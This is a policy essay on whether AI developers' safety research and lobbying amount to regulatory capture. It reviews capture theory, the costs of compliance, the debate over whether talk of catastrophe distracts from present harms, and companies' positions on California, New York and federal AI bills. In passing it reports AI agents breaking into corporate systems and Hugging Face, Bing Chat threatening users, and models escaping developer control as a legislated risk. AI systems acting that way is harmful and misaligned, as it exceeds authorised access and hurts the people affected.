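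In Bruce Yandle's theory of regulation, Baptists make the moral argument for a rule and bootleggers profit from it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. A developer that publishes research on danger could fill both roles, because it supplies the moral argument and may also profit from the rule. Yandle described something similar in climate policy, where he wrote that bootleggers were appearing "in Baptist costumes". A developer can fill both roles without bribery or even bad faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about capture in general, which "need not be a corrupt" process.

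Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for regulatory capture, describes the injustices that captured safety rules could create, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. His definition requires powerful organisations to use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, so a rule that happens to suit a large company would not qualify. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites him for three reasons why AI is especially susceptible: the technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These are good reasons to expect capture, but they don't show that it has happened. Companies' greater knowledge is also the main reason for lawmakers to listen to them.

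### What a fixed cost does to a small firm

Suppose a law makes every AI developer pay for tests, an annual audit and a compliance department, which together cost $10 million a year whatever the developer's size. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance. A start-up with $20 million would spend half, and would probably have to find new investors or give up. If it gave up and the large company took over all its customers, the large company would gain $20 million in revenue, twice what it spent on compliance. These numbers are invented, but they show how a company could sincerely complain about the cost of a rule and still benefit from it.

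Several critics argue that safety regulation protects large AI companies from new competitors. In RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest*, Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a dean at the University of Baltimore, wrote that strict regulation seems "less a brake than a moat" for a company of Anthropic's size. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) gives the example of a ten-person start-up that can't staff a complicated compliance regime. Sacks complained in August 2026 that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune countered in the headline of its article on the remark (2026) that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because established companies can thrive in an industry that newcomers can't enter.

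A revenue threshold answers this objection, at least in the simple case. If the law exempts every developer with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing and the large company still pays its $10 million. A company that has just crossed the line pays 2 percent of its revenue, which is unwelcome but not ruinous. Amodei has defended California's AI transparency law, SB 53, partly because it treats large and small developers differently. He said Anthropic wanted neither to hold back competitors nor to be accused of it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

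Whether a threshold exempts start-ups depends on what it measures. A law that applied to models above a certain size would cover a start-up that trained a very large model, even if the company had little revenue. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends that laws cover large developers rather than particular models. A law that exempts small firms may still reflect industry influence. Stigler observed that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market, so they often get favourable terms. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent, but Stigler still considered the quotas a gift to the industry at the public's expense.

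A generous threshold answers the objection about the ten-person firm much better than it answers LeCun's, because it may still leave makers of open-weight models exposed. Meta is far too big for any small-firm exemption. More importantly, some duties are difficult for even the richest open-weight developer to meet. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor customers, add safeguards later or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can do none of this to their copies. A law that required such control could therefore amount to a ban on open release, and the start-ups that build on free models would lose their supplier even if the law exempted them.

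Open-weight models are riskier in some respects for the same reason that such a law is hard on their developers. Users can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and share the altered version. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that she didn't accept that this mainly helps security researchers and thought the harm outweighed the benefit. A restriction on open release might protect both the public and Anthropic's revenue. Deciding whether it was worth having would require evidence about how much harm the altered models do.

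### Chinese competition and share listings

In 2026 critics could point to a more specific commercial motive, competition from Chinese companies that offered open-weight models at lower prices than American developers charged. Mozilla estimated in a September report that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic, normally rivals, were both warning policymakers about Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" to ask for slower development then. She believed the companies had both real safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety".

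The companies' plans to go public made the timing look worse, because investors pay more for a business that competitors can't easily undercut. Von Thun said the developers "don't have huge moats" despite their many users. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan column, noted in September that Anthropic was aiming to go public the following month after losing between $10 billion and $15 billion from 2021 through 2025. It called regulation "the cheapest advantage available" to companies that had never made an annual profit. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an equally hostile blog post, reported by December that Anthropic had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

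This version of the argument explains the 2026 calls for a slowdown better than it explains the earlier warnings. Anthropic told the Senate about biological weapons in July 2023, long before cheap Chinese models threatened its sales. The motive is plausible, but a share listing also gives a company reasons to sound less alarming, as Amodei's and Altman's softer predictions about jobs suggest.

The critics also disagree about how strong the leading companies are. In September 2026, Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly" at the frontier, while von Thun called such companies "definitely vulnerable". Both could be right, since a company can lead in ability and still lose customers who would settle for something cheaper. But if Sacks is right, the danger is a rule that keeps the current leaders in place, and if von Thun is right, lawmakers should most closely examine measures against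 cheap substitutes. Von Thun opposed closing the market completely to foreign AI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) warned that vague regulatory threats against Chinese models could work as protectionism without anyone having to prove unfair pricing.

### Stakes on both sides

Many of the accusers have commercial interests too. Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures, which in July 2025 invested in Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for government contractors. He has said that he and the firm sold most of their AI and cryptocurrency holdings, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*. Huang lobbied for chip exports to China and for access to open-source AI, both of which suited Nvidia, as Ya Libnan's *Nvidia live updates* (2026) observed. When he resigned, he owned about 3.6 percent of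 the company, according to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026). Anthropic's defenders have such interests too. The investor Reid Hoffman called it "one of the good guys" while acknowledging that his firm had invested in it, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

The opposition's wealth matters for Stigler's theory as well as for fairness. The industries he studied won privileges because the people who paid for them were scattered and barely noticed the cost. He expected organised opponents to delay or prevent a rule, and found that states with more livestock per rural resident licensed veterinarians, whose customers were farmers, later. The opponents of AI regulation include some of the richest companies in the world. By October 2025, technology companies had put more than $100 million into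 political committees favourable to the AI industry, tportal reported. Anthropic would find it much harder to win a quiet privilege at these companies' expense than the railways did at the expense of truckers.

Some critics concede that the warnings may be sincere. Von Thun said that many of these views were "very genuinely held", and even Huang granted in January that the pessimists were saying "a lot of very sensible things". Sincerity doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since people find it easier to believe in a danger when the remedy would help them. But it does make Sacks's accusation of a "strategy" hard to prove.

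A commercial motive does not show that a finding is false. Michael Burry, the investor known for foreseeing the 2008 housing collapse, dismissed the AI warnings as self-serving "hype and puffery". Goble (2026) replied in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that a real danger and a commercial advantage can exist together. If a laboratory reports that its model helped a tester break into a network, that report is true or false regardless of what the laboratory hoped to gain. A financial interest is a good reason to check the test more carefully. Likewise, Sacks's investments don't make him wrong about fixed costs.

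Sacks's best argument in September 2026 doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He wrote that if the unreleased models were so dangerous, the two leading companies could slow down without asking permission, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a company can do this to some extent, but one that stops for long may lose its customers to a rival. A joint halt would require two dominant competitors to agree to hold back a product, which raises the antitrust problem that Sacks told the companies to stop worrying about. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel, then said they could just "agree not to build" superintelligence.

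Townhall's column on capture points out that Amodei's September essay called for audits but did not mention product liability, a company's legal responsibility for harm its products cause. Support for liability is a sharper test of what the companies want, because an audit costs a large developer little relative to its revenue, while liability grows with the damage its models do. One essay's omission is weak evidence, but a developer that supported stricter liability for itself would be much harder to accuse of seeking protection from competitors.

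## The charge that company science weakens public regulation

Other critics have the opposite fear from Sacks and Huang. They think AI companies use their research and scientists to get rules that are too weak, come too late or address the wrong harms.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call this kind of outcome corrosive capture. It occurs when companies weaken regulation or its enforcement below what the legislature intended or the public interest requires. Companies profit from corrosive capture by avoiding a cost, whereas in Stigler's model they seek regulation and profit from it because it keeps competitors out. One method of corrosive capture is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal savings institutions.

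In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judged that industries now probably push for less regulation considerably more often than they push for more. Companies can unite behind less regulation fairly easily because lower costs help all of them, while a barrier to entry helps some at the expense of others. Rules that companies have weakened also need a different remedy from the abolition that Stigler's followers often recommended for captured regulation, because abolishing these rules would give the companies the rest of what they wanted.

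A single rule could justify both charges. If lawmakers required an expensive audit that never stopped anyone from releasing a dangerous model, they would burden start-ups without protecting the public.

Carpenter and Moss set the same standard of proof for every kind of capture. An accuser must define the public interest in terms that others can dispute, and show that policy moved against it, that the industry intended the change, and that the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They don't accept motive alone as proof, and they think people diagnose capture too readily.

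### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this demand. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint in September 2026, telling the Associated Press that the companies were more comfortable discussing existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) than surveillance, data centres or war. She pointed out in the Los Angeles Times that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people.

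The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives the example of Lavender, an AI tool that the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to 2024 reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham. The article argues that such a system does harm by obeying its operators. Research on preventing AI from escaping human control would not prevent that harm.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, worked on safety at OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, according to the institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*. The institute reported that she thinks Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from current products, including chatbots' ordinary mistakes. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, she said that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped them well before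 they reached Hugging Face's data, according to the institute.

The companies have admitted to failed monitoring and lax operational security, which partly supports her argument. Lawmakers who see such breaches only as a preview of superintelligence may overlook routine security standards that would help now.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the more serious accusation that talk of catastrophe lowers safety standards. Societies normally decide how much risk they will accept from a dangerous technology, and engineers then have to show that a system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have instead proposed their own limits, citing an arms race and speculative existential risks. They say the companies have also replaced established safety methods with vaguer ones, which makes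 it easier for armed forces to adopt unreliable systems. OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024. If officials did accept a lower standard because of such arguments, this would be a clear case of corrosive capture, since defence systems already have safety requirements that can be weakened. Procurement records could help show whether officials did so.

The simpler claim, that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, depends on several causal steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges. One step is that such talk increased hype and investment. The paper suggests that ChatGPT more likely caused the investment, which then increased concern about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, that would not show that the money drew attention away from present harms.

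Companies also publish research on present harms, and lawmakers sometimes act on it, as they did after Anthropic's report on Chinese espionage. In September 2026, Alex Krasodomski of the British institute Chatham House warned that long-term risks must not hide AI's current effects. But he said that few people understood those effects better than the companies, and he praised an Anthropic report on the misuse of its products, according to Shorouk News' *باحث بريطاني*.

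### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

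In the first study, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, though these should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. In the third study, the increase for immediate harms was smaller and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

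One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction, and the third and largest study found no such drop. Participants in that study thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

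The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. Zvi Mowshowitz goes too far in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* when he takes them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Survey respondents can raise all their ratings at once, but a congressional committee has a limited number of days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the study leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

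The evidence about institutions is suggestive at best. In October 2026, computer scientist Stephen Casper said in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that evaluations by AI companies and by the British and American government institutes were mainly concerned with biological, chemical and cyber risks. That list does not include surveillance or military targeting. The companies may have influenced the governments' priorities, as Anthropic tried to do with its biology briefings in 2023. But officials could also have chosen these risks because they are grave and can be tested for in a laboratory. A study that tracked committee agendas or research budgets before and after companies' warnings would be much more informative than another survey of the public.

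### Whether companies absorb the demand for action

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads a safety advocacy organisation, makes almost the opposite complaint to Shoker's. He believes AI could cause a catastrophe, and he worries that the companies are responding to public alarm with promises that make stronger action less likely.

More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition in late July 2026 calling for a way to slow development, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 170 million views within a week. Amodei published his essay on slowing down four days after Coxon's first post. The leading companies suggested slowing voluntarily, while some experts and officials asked for government restrictions.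 Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that all this talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will".

Railway companies once considered a similar strategy. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission regulating the railways satisfied the "popular clamor" for government supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". His letter clearly describes how a weak regulator could protect an industry from stronger regulation. But Carpenter and Moss point out that scholars have often treated the letter as proof that the railways controlled the commission, when it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

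Kokotajlo's charge is hard to prove for a similar reason. He would have to show that lawmakers would have done more if the companies had promised less. Events in 2023 count somewhat against him, because President Biden ordered companies to share safety results after they had made their voluntary commitments. In September 2026 President Trump was calling talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax", so it is hard to name a federal law that the companies' offers prevented. Company promises might matter more in the states, where Democratic governors were hurrying to show they took the warnings seriously. Kokotajlo would have much better evidence if a company promised outside audits and then lobbied against a state law requiring them.

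### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The third version of the charge concerns scientists who ask for more evidence before lawmakers act. On September 24, 2024, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a short statement prompted partly by arguments over SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models. The statement said that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". The academics feared that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They presented this as a middle way between strong regulation aimed at extreme risks and no regulation.

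The statement called for researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger that an AI model adds beyond what people can already do with tools like search engines. It also favoured more transparency, laboratory tests for dangerous abilities and reports of harm after a model's release, and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. It left for further study which developers a transparency law should cover and how much they should disclose. Its four milestones were a list of risks, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances.

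Politicians and investors were making similar arguments. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted to keep the existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risks.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from getting the evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information and often have reasons to keep it private. After Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report explaining them. Companies may even avoid recording a danger, because lawyers warn that such documents can be used against them in court. Some harms are also harder to measure, so a government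 that waits for good data will tend to neglect them.

Casper and his co-authors therefore separate two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, as food laws ban certain ingredients. Process rules govern how developers work and what they must document, as food laws require nutrition labels. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the United States had achieved only one, a government institute for studying AI, and proposals partly covered two more.

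This is a strong argument for disclosure laws, and it resembles Amodei's case for regulating in stages. It is weaker as an attack on the original statement, which also supported transparency. Casper and colleagues mention most of the statement's transparency proposals only in a footnote, where they fairly object that it gave regulators no particular role in carrying them out. The two groups agreed on much of what governments should know, but only the critics said governments should immediately start requiring its disclosure.

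The critics also found that five of the seventeen authors had undisclosed industry ties. Joelle Pineau was Meta's vice president for AI research, but the statement listed only McGill University beside her name. The other four had co-founded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl), and Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale). Regulation might affect any of these companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying, without naming the companies, that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the statement reflected their personal views.

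All seventeen gave a fuller answer in July 2025, when they published a revised proposal with three new co-authors, though they did not present it as a rebuttal. This time they disclosed industry ties, including Li's to World Labs, Stoica's to Databricks, one author's part-time job at Meta and another's consulting for Nvidia. They urged policymakers to require more disclosure from major AI companies and to protect outside researchers from legal action, and no longer asked for a high evidentiary standard. They also cited the critics' paper when acknowledging that people had sometimes misused evidence-based policy.

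The missing disclosures were a fault, because a lawmaker reading the statement would have taken it for the view of disinterested academics. They establish a conflict of interest but fall well short of establishing corrosive capture. Nobody has shown that a company arranged the statement or that the statement influenced Newsom's veto. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one group.

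By October 2026 lawmakers had more evidence about AI risks. AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into hundreds of corporate and government systems that year, and Casper told the Harvard Gazette that such events had provoked "a reckoning" over those risks. Anthropic found its own breaches only when it looked for them, so requiring companies to report incidents would have achieved little unless they were also required to monitor for them.

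### What survives of the tobacco comparison

Casper and his co-authors compare calls for more evidence on AI with campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They invite readers to guess who said each of a set of unlabelled quotations. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 and opposed any action without "reasonably positive evidence". Another comes from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047 and wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise". The close resemblance proves little, because an honest person who thought the evidence was weak would use much the same words.

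Unlike the tobacco companies, which denied that their product was dangerous, Anthropic and OpenAI say publicly that theirs might be. The tobacco comparison fits other people in the AI debate better. LeCun dismissed catastrophic risks while working for Meta, and Huang called the alarm about AI excessive while running Nvidia. Some people also play down present harms. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, called action against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". This doesn't show that they were wrong or insincere, but they either stood to gain from delay, as the tobacco companies did, or worked alongside companies that would. Their demands for proof therefore deserve the same scrutiny as Amodei's warnings.

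The part of the tobacco comparison that concerns control over evidence also applies to AI companies that announce dangers. S. J. Green ran research at British American Tobacco while helping the company to delay action on smoking. He later broke with it and wrote that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". AI companies also employ many of the people who study their products, choose which results to publish, and fund much academic research. A company can be frank about one danger and still withhold the records that outsiders would need to judge another.

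The comparison with tobacco also obscures a difference in the evidence. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking was killing people, so demanding more proof meant refusing to accept their findings. The worst dangers of AI are still predictions, so asking for better evidence of them is more reasonable. The early research on the ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also discuss, is a closer parallel. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction gave people a reason to look. Lawmakers could likewise require AI companies to look for predicted harms, without first deciding whether those asking for more evidence are acting in bad faith.

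## What AI companies have asked lawmakers for

If AI companies use safety rules to shut out competitors, we would expect them to ask for expensive requirements and resist exemptions for small firms. If they want weak regulation, we would expect them to oppose binding requirements, try to limit regulators' powers and ask Congress to override stricter state laws. The companies have now taken positions on enough measures to test these predictions.

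| Measure | What it would require | Company positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Safety tests and a way to shut down very expensive models | Anthropic gave qualified support after amendments; OpenAI and Meta opposed it | Vetoed |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Voluntary route to complying with the AI Act | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed; Meta refused | In use |
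| SB 53, California (2025) | Published safety plans and incident reports | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI now lists it among laws it supported | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | OpenAI says it supported it | Law |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Similar to SB 53, plus outside audits | OpenAI endorsed it | Law |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Licensed auditors and a three-year override of state laws on AI development | OpenAI favoured the sponsors' approach; Anthropic opposed any override without a rigorous federal law | The sponsors introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July |
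| Senate negotiations (autumn 2026) | A duty to take reasonable care, government audits and an override of some state laws | OpenAI was the most supportive; Anthropic was sceptical | Stalled |

### State laws and the European code

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to develop. It would have required developers to test these models for safety and plan how to turn them off, which Cyprus Mail (2024) called "effectively a kill switch". In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new regulator and to penalise companies only after harm occurred. Wiener's August amendments dropped the regulator, removed a perjury penalty and changed the legal standard for developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

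Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was "not certain of this". Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the company had helped influence the revisions. Meta said the bill would stifle innovation, and OpenAI argued in a letter to Wiener that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government.

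The bill exempted almost all start-ups, so it would have done little to help a company shut them out. If Anthropic had wanted no law, it could have joined OpenAI and Meta in opposing the bill. It accepted the bill's duties but helped to remove some of the provisions for enforcing them, and it took a similar approach in 2026.

In July 2025 the European Union issued a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. In August OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat companies that had signed the code, or had testing agreements with the federal government, as complying with the state's rules. This would have left California with less to enforce, but it was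 not simply a request for weaker duties, because the European code is in some ways more demanding than California's law.

On September 8, 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, according to KQED. The bill required the biggest developers to disclose their safety procedures and report critical incidents within 15 days. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) cited the lessons of SB 1047 and said it would still prefer a federal law to a patchwork of state laws. The law is easy to satisfy. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, notes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a "barebones framework" that describes its practices only in general terms.

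New York's RAISE Act has transparency rules that Bullock considers substantially identical to California's, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois added compulsory audits by outside firms. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that Nathan Calvin, a frequent critic of OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised when the company endorsed the Illinois approach. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls the strategy "reverse federalism". He argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that states can align their rules while the federal government builds towards a national standard.

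OpenAI went further in September 2026, endorsing four more California bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). One would set independence and transparency requirements for AI auditors. Another would require age checks and independent audits for companion chatbots, and would apply to companies like OpenAI. A third regulates companies that make synthetic DNA, so it would place little burden on OpenAI. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills earlier, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

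He also claimed that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. At least for SB 53, that support came after Anthropic's, so a lawmaker who reads the list as a record of early commitment would be misled. Still, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and its 2026 endorsements are a real change.

### From a ban on state laws to federal audits

OpenAI has changed its requests to Congress. In May 2023, its CEO, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In May 2025, he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

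In submissions to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI and Google asked for federal law to preempt state rules on frontier models. Amazon complained about a "patchwork" without explicitly asking for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic didn't mention it, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The trade group TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. Anthropic was a TechNet member, but by May it was lobbying Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years (Albergotti 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from the bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

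Anthropic's research had more influence on the next federal proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of the House, had tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a preemption bill. Bullock reports that Lori Trahan wrote that she decided to support one because of the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities. This is unusually direct evidence that a developer's findings influenced a legislator, though it does not show that Anthropic chose what went into the bill.

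The two members released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and the most powerful models would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. These developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange, states could not regulate AI development for three years. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but opposed passing it because he thought it overrode too much state law. He also noted that a company might not have to act if an auditor found its safeguards inadequate.

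OpenAI had published a blueprint two days before the draft came out. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found that the blueprint specified preemption of state laws far more fully than the methods for measuring what models can do. OpenAI was also pressing Congress and the administration to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing office, a central role in deciding which systems to review (OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI*). The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, told Congress on June 10 not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law.

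In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require only "very large" developers to have a licensed body continually judge whether their safety plans were adequate. These are companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, in the newsletter amuseonx, warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could still work like a ban on new competitors. But any delays in assessment would fall first on the leading companies, since no others would need it.

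CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI first endorsed the bill's compulsory audits but not the whole bill. In mid-September Lehane said the company favoured both the House framework and a proposal taking shape in the Senate: "Whatever we can get through." NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* also quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, who would suspect AI companies of "moat digging" if they asked for antitrust exemptions to coordinate on safety. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an exemption.

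In Senate negotiations, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test AI developers' products and demand proof that the developers were taking reasonable precautions. A federal court might have a role in blocking unsafe models, and states would lose the power to enforce some of their own laws, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on a text that the public had not seen (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

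OpenAI was the talks' strongest supporter. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that Anthropic was sceptical, along with Democrats and safety groups who said the negotiations risked letting the industry police itself. Anonymous sources told Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put a deal on hold, according to Newsquawk. Anthropic reportedly wanted companies to disclose risks publicly, but opposed giving the government a continuing power to seek injunctions. The sources may have had their own reasons for blaming Anthropic, although the company's draft bill showed a similar preference.

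By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats then won both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

The companies used their research mainly to argue that Congress should act soon. Lehane cited the abilities of OpenAI's Astra model, early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay by the company's chief scientist. None of this bears on whether federal law should override state audit rules or who should license auditors. The companies had preferences and legal arguments on those questions, but lawmakers had no reason to treat them as scientific findings.

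### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson described it as a version of the Advanced AI Framework, the policy plan Anthropic published in June, but the bill differs from the plan on important points.

In the framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the government explore licensing outside evaluators. To stop companies from choosing a lenient one, it suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Under the draft bill, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

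The draft also narrowed the power to block a model. The framework would have let an agency do so if a company failed to complete its evaluations, if the evaluator lacked time or access, or if a review found a significant risk of catastrophe. It listed court approval as one possible safeguard against abuse. The draft required a foreseeable and imminent risk of either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The framework had covered a fourth danger, AI that accelerates the other three by automating research.

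Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reported that the draft would let only the Commerce Department act against a dangerous model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could halt a model independently. The draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports. It did not meet the condition Anthropic had set in June, when it wrote that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework".

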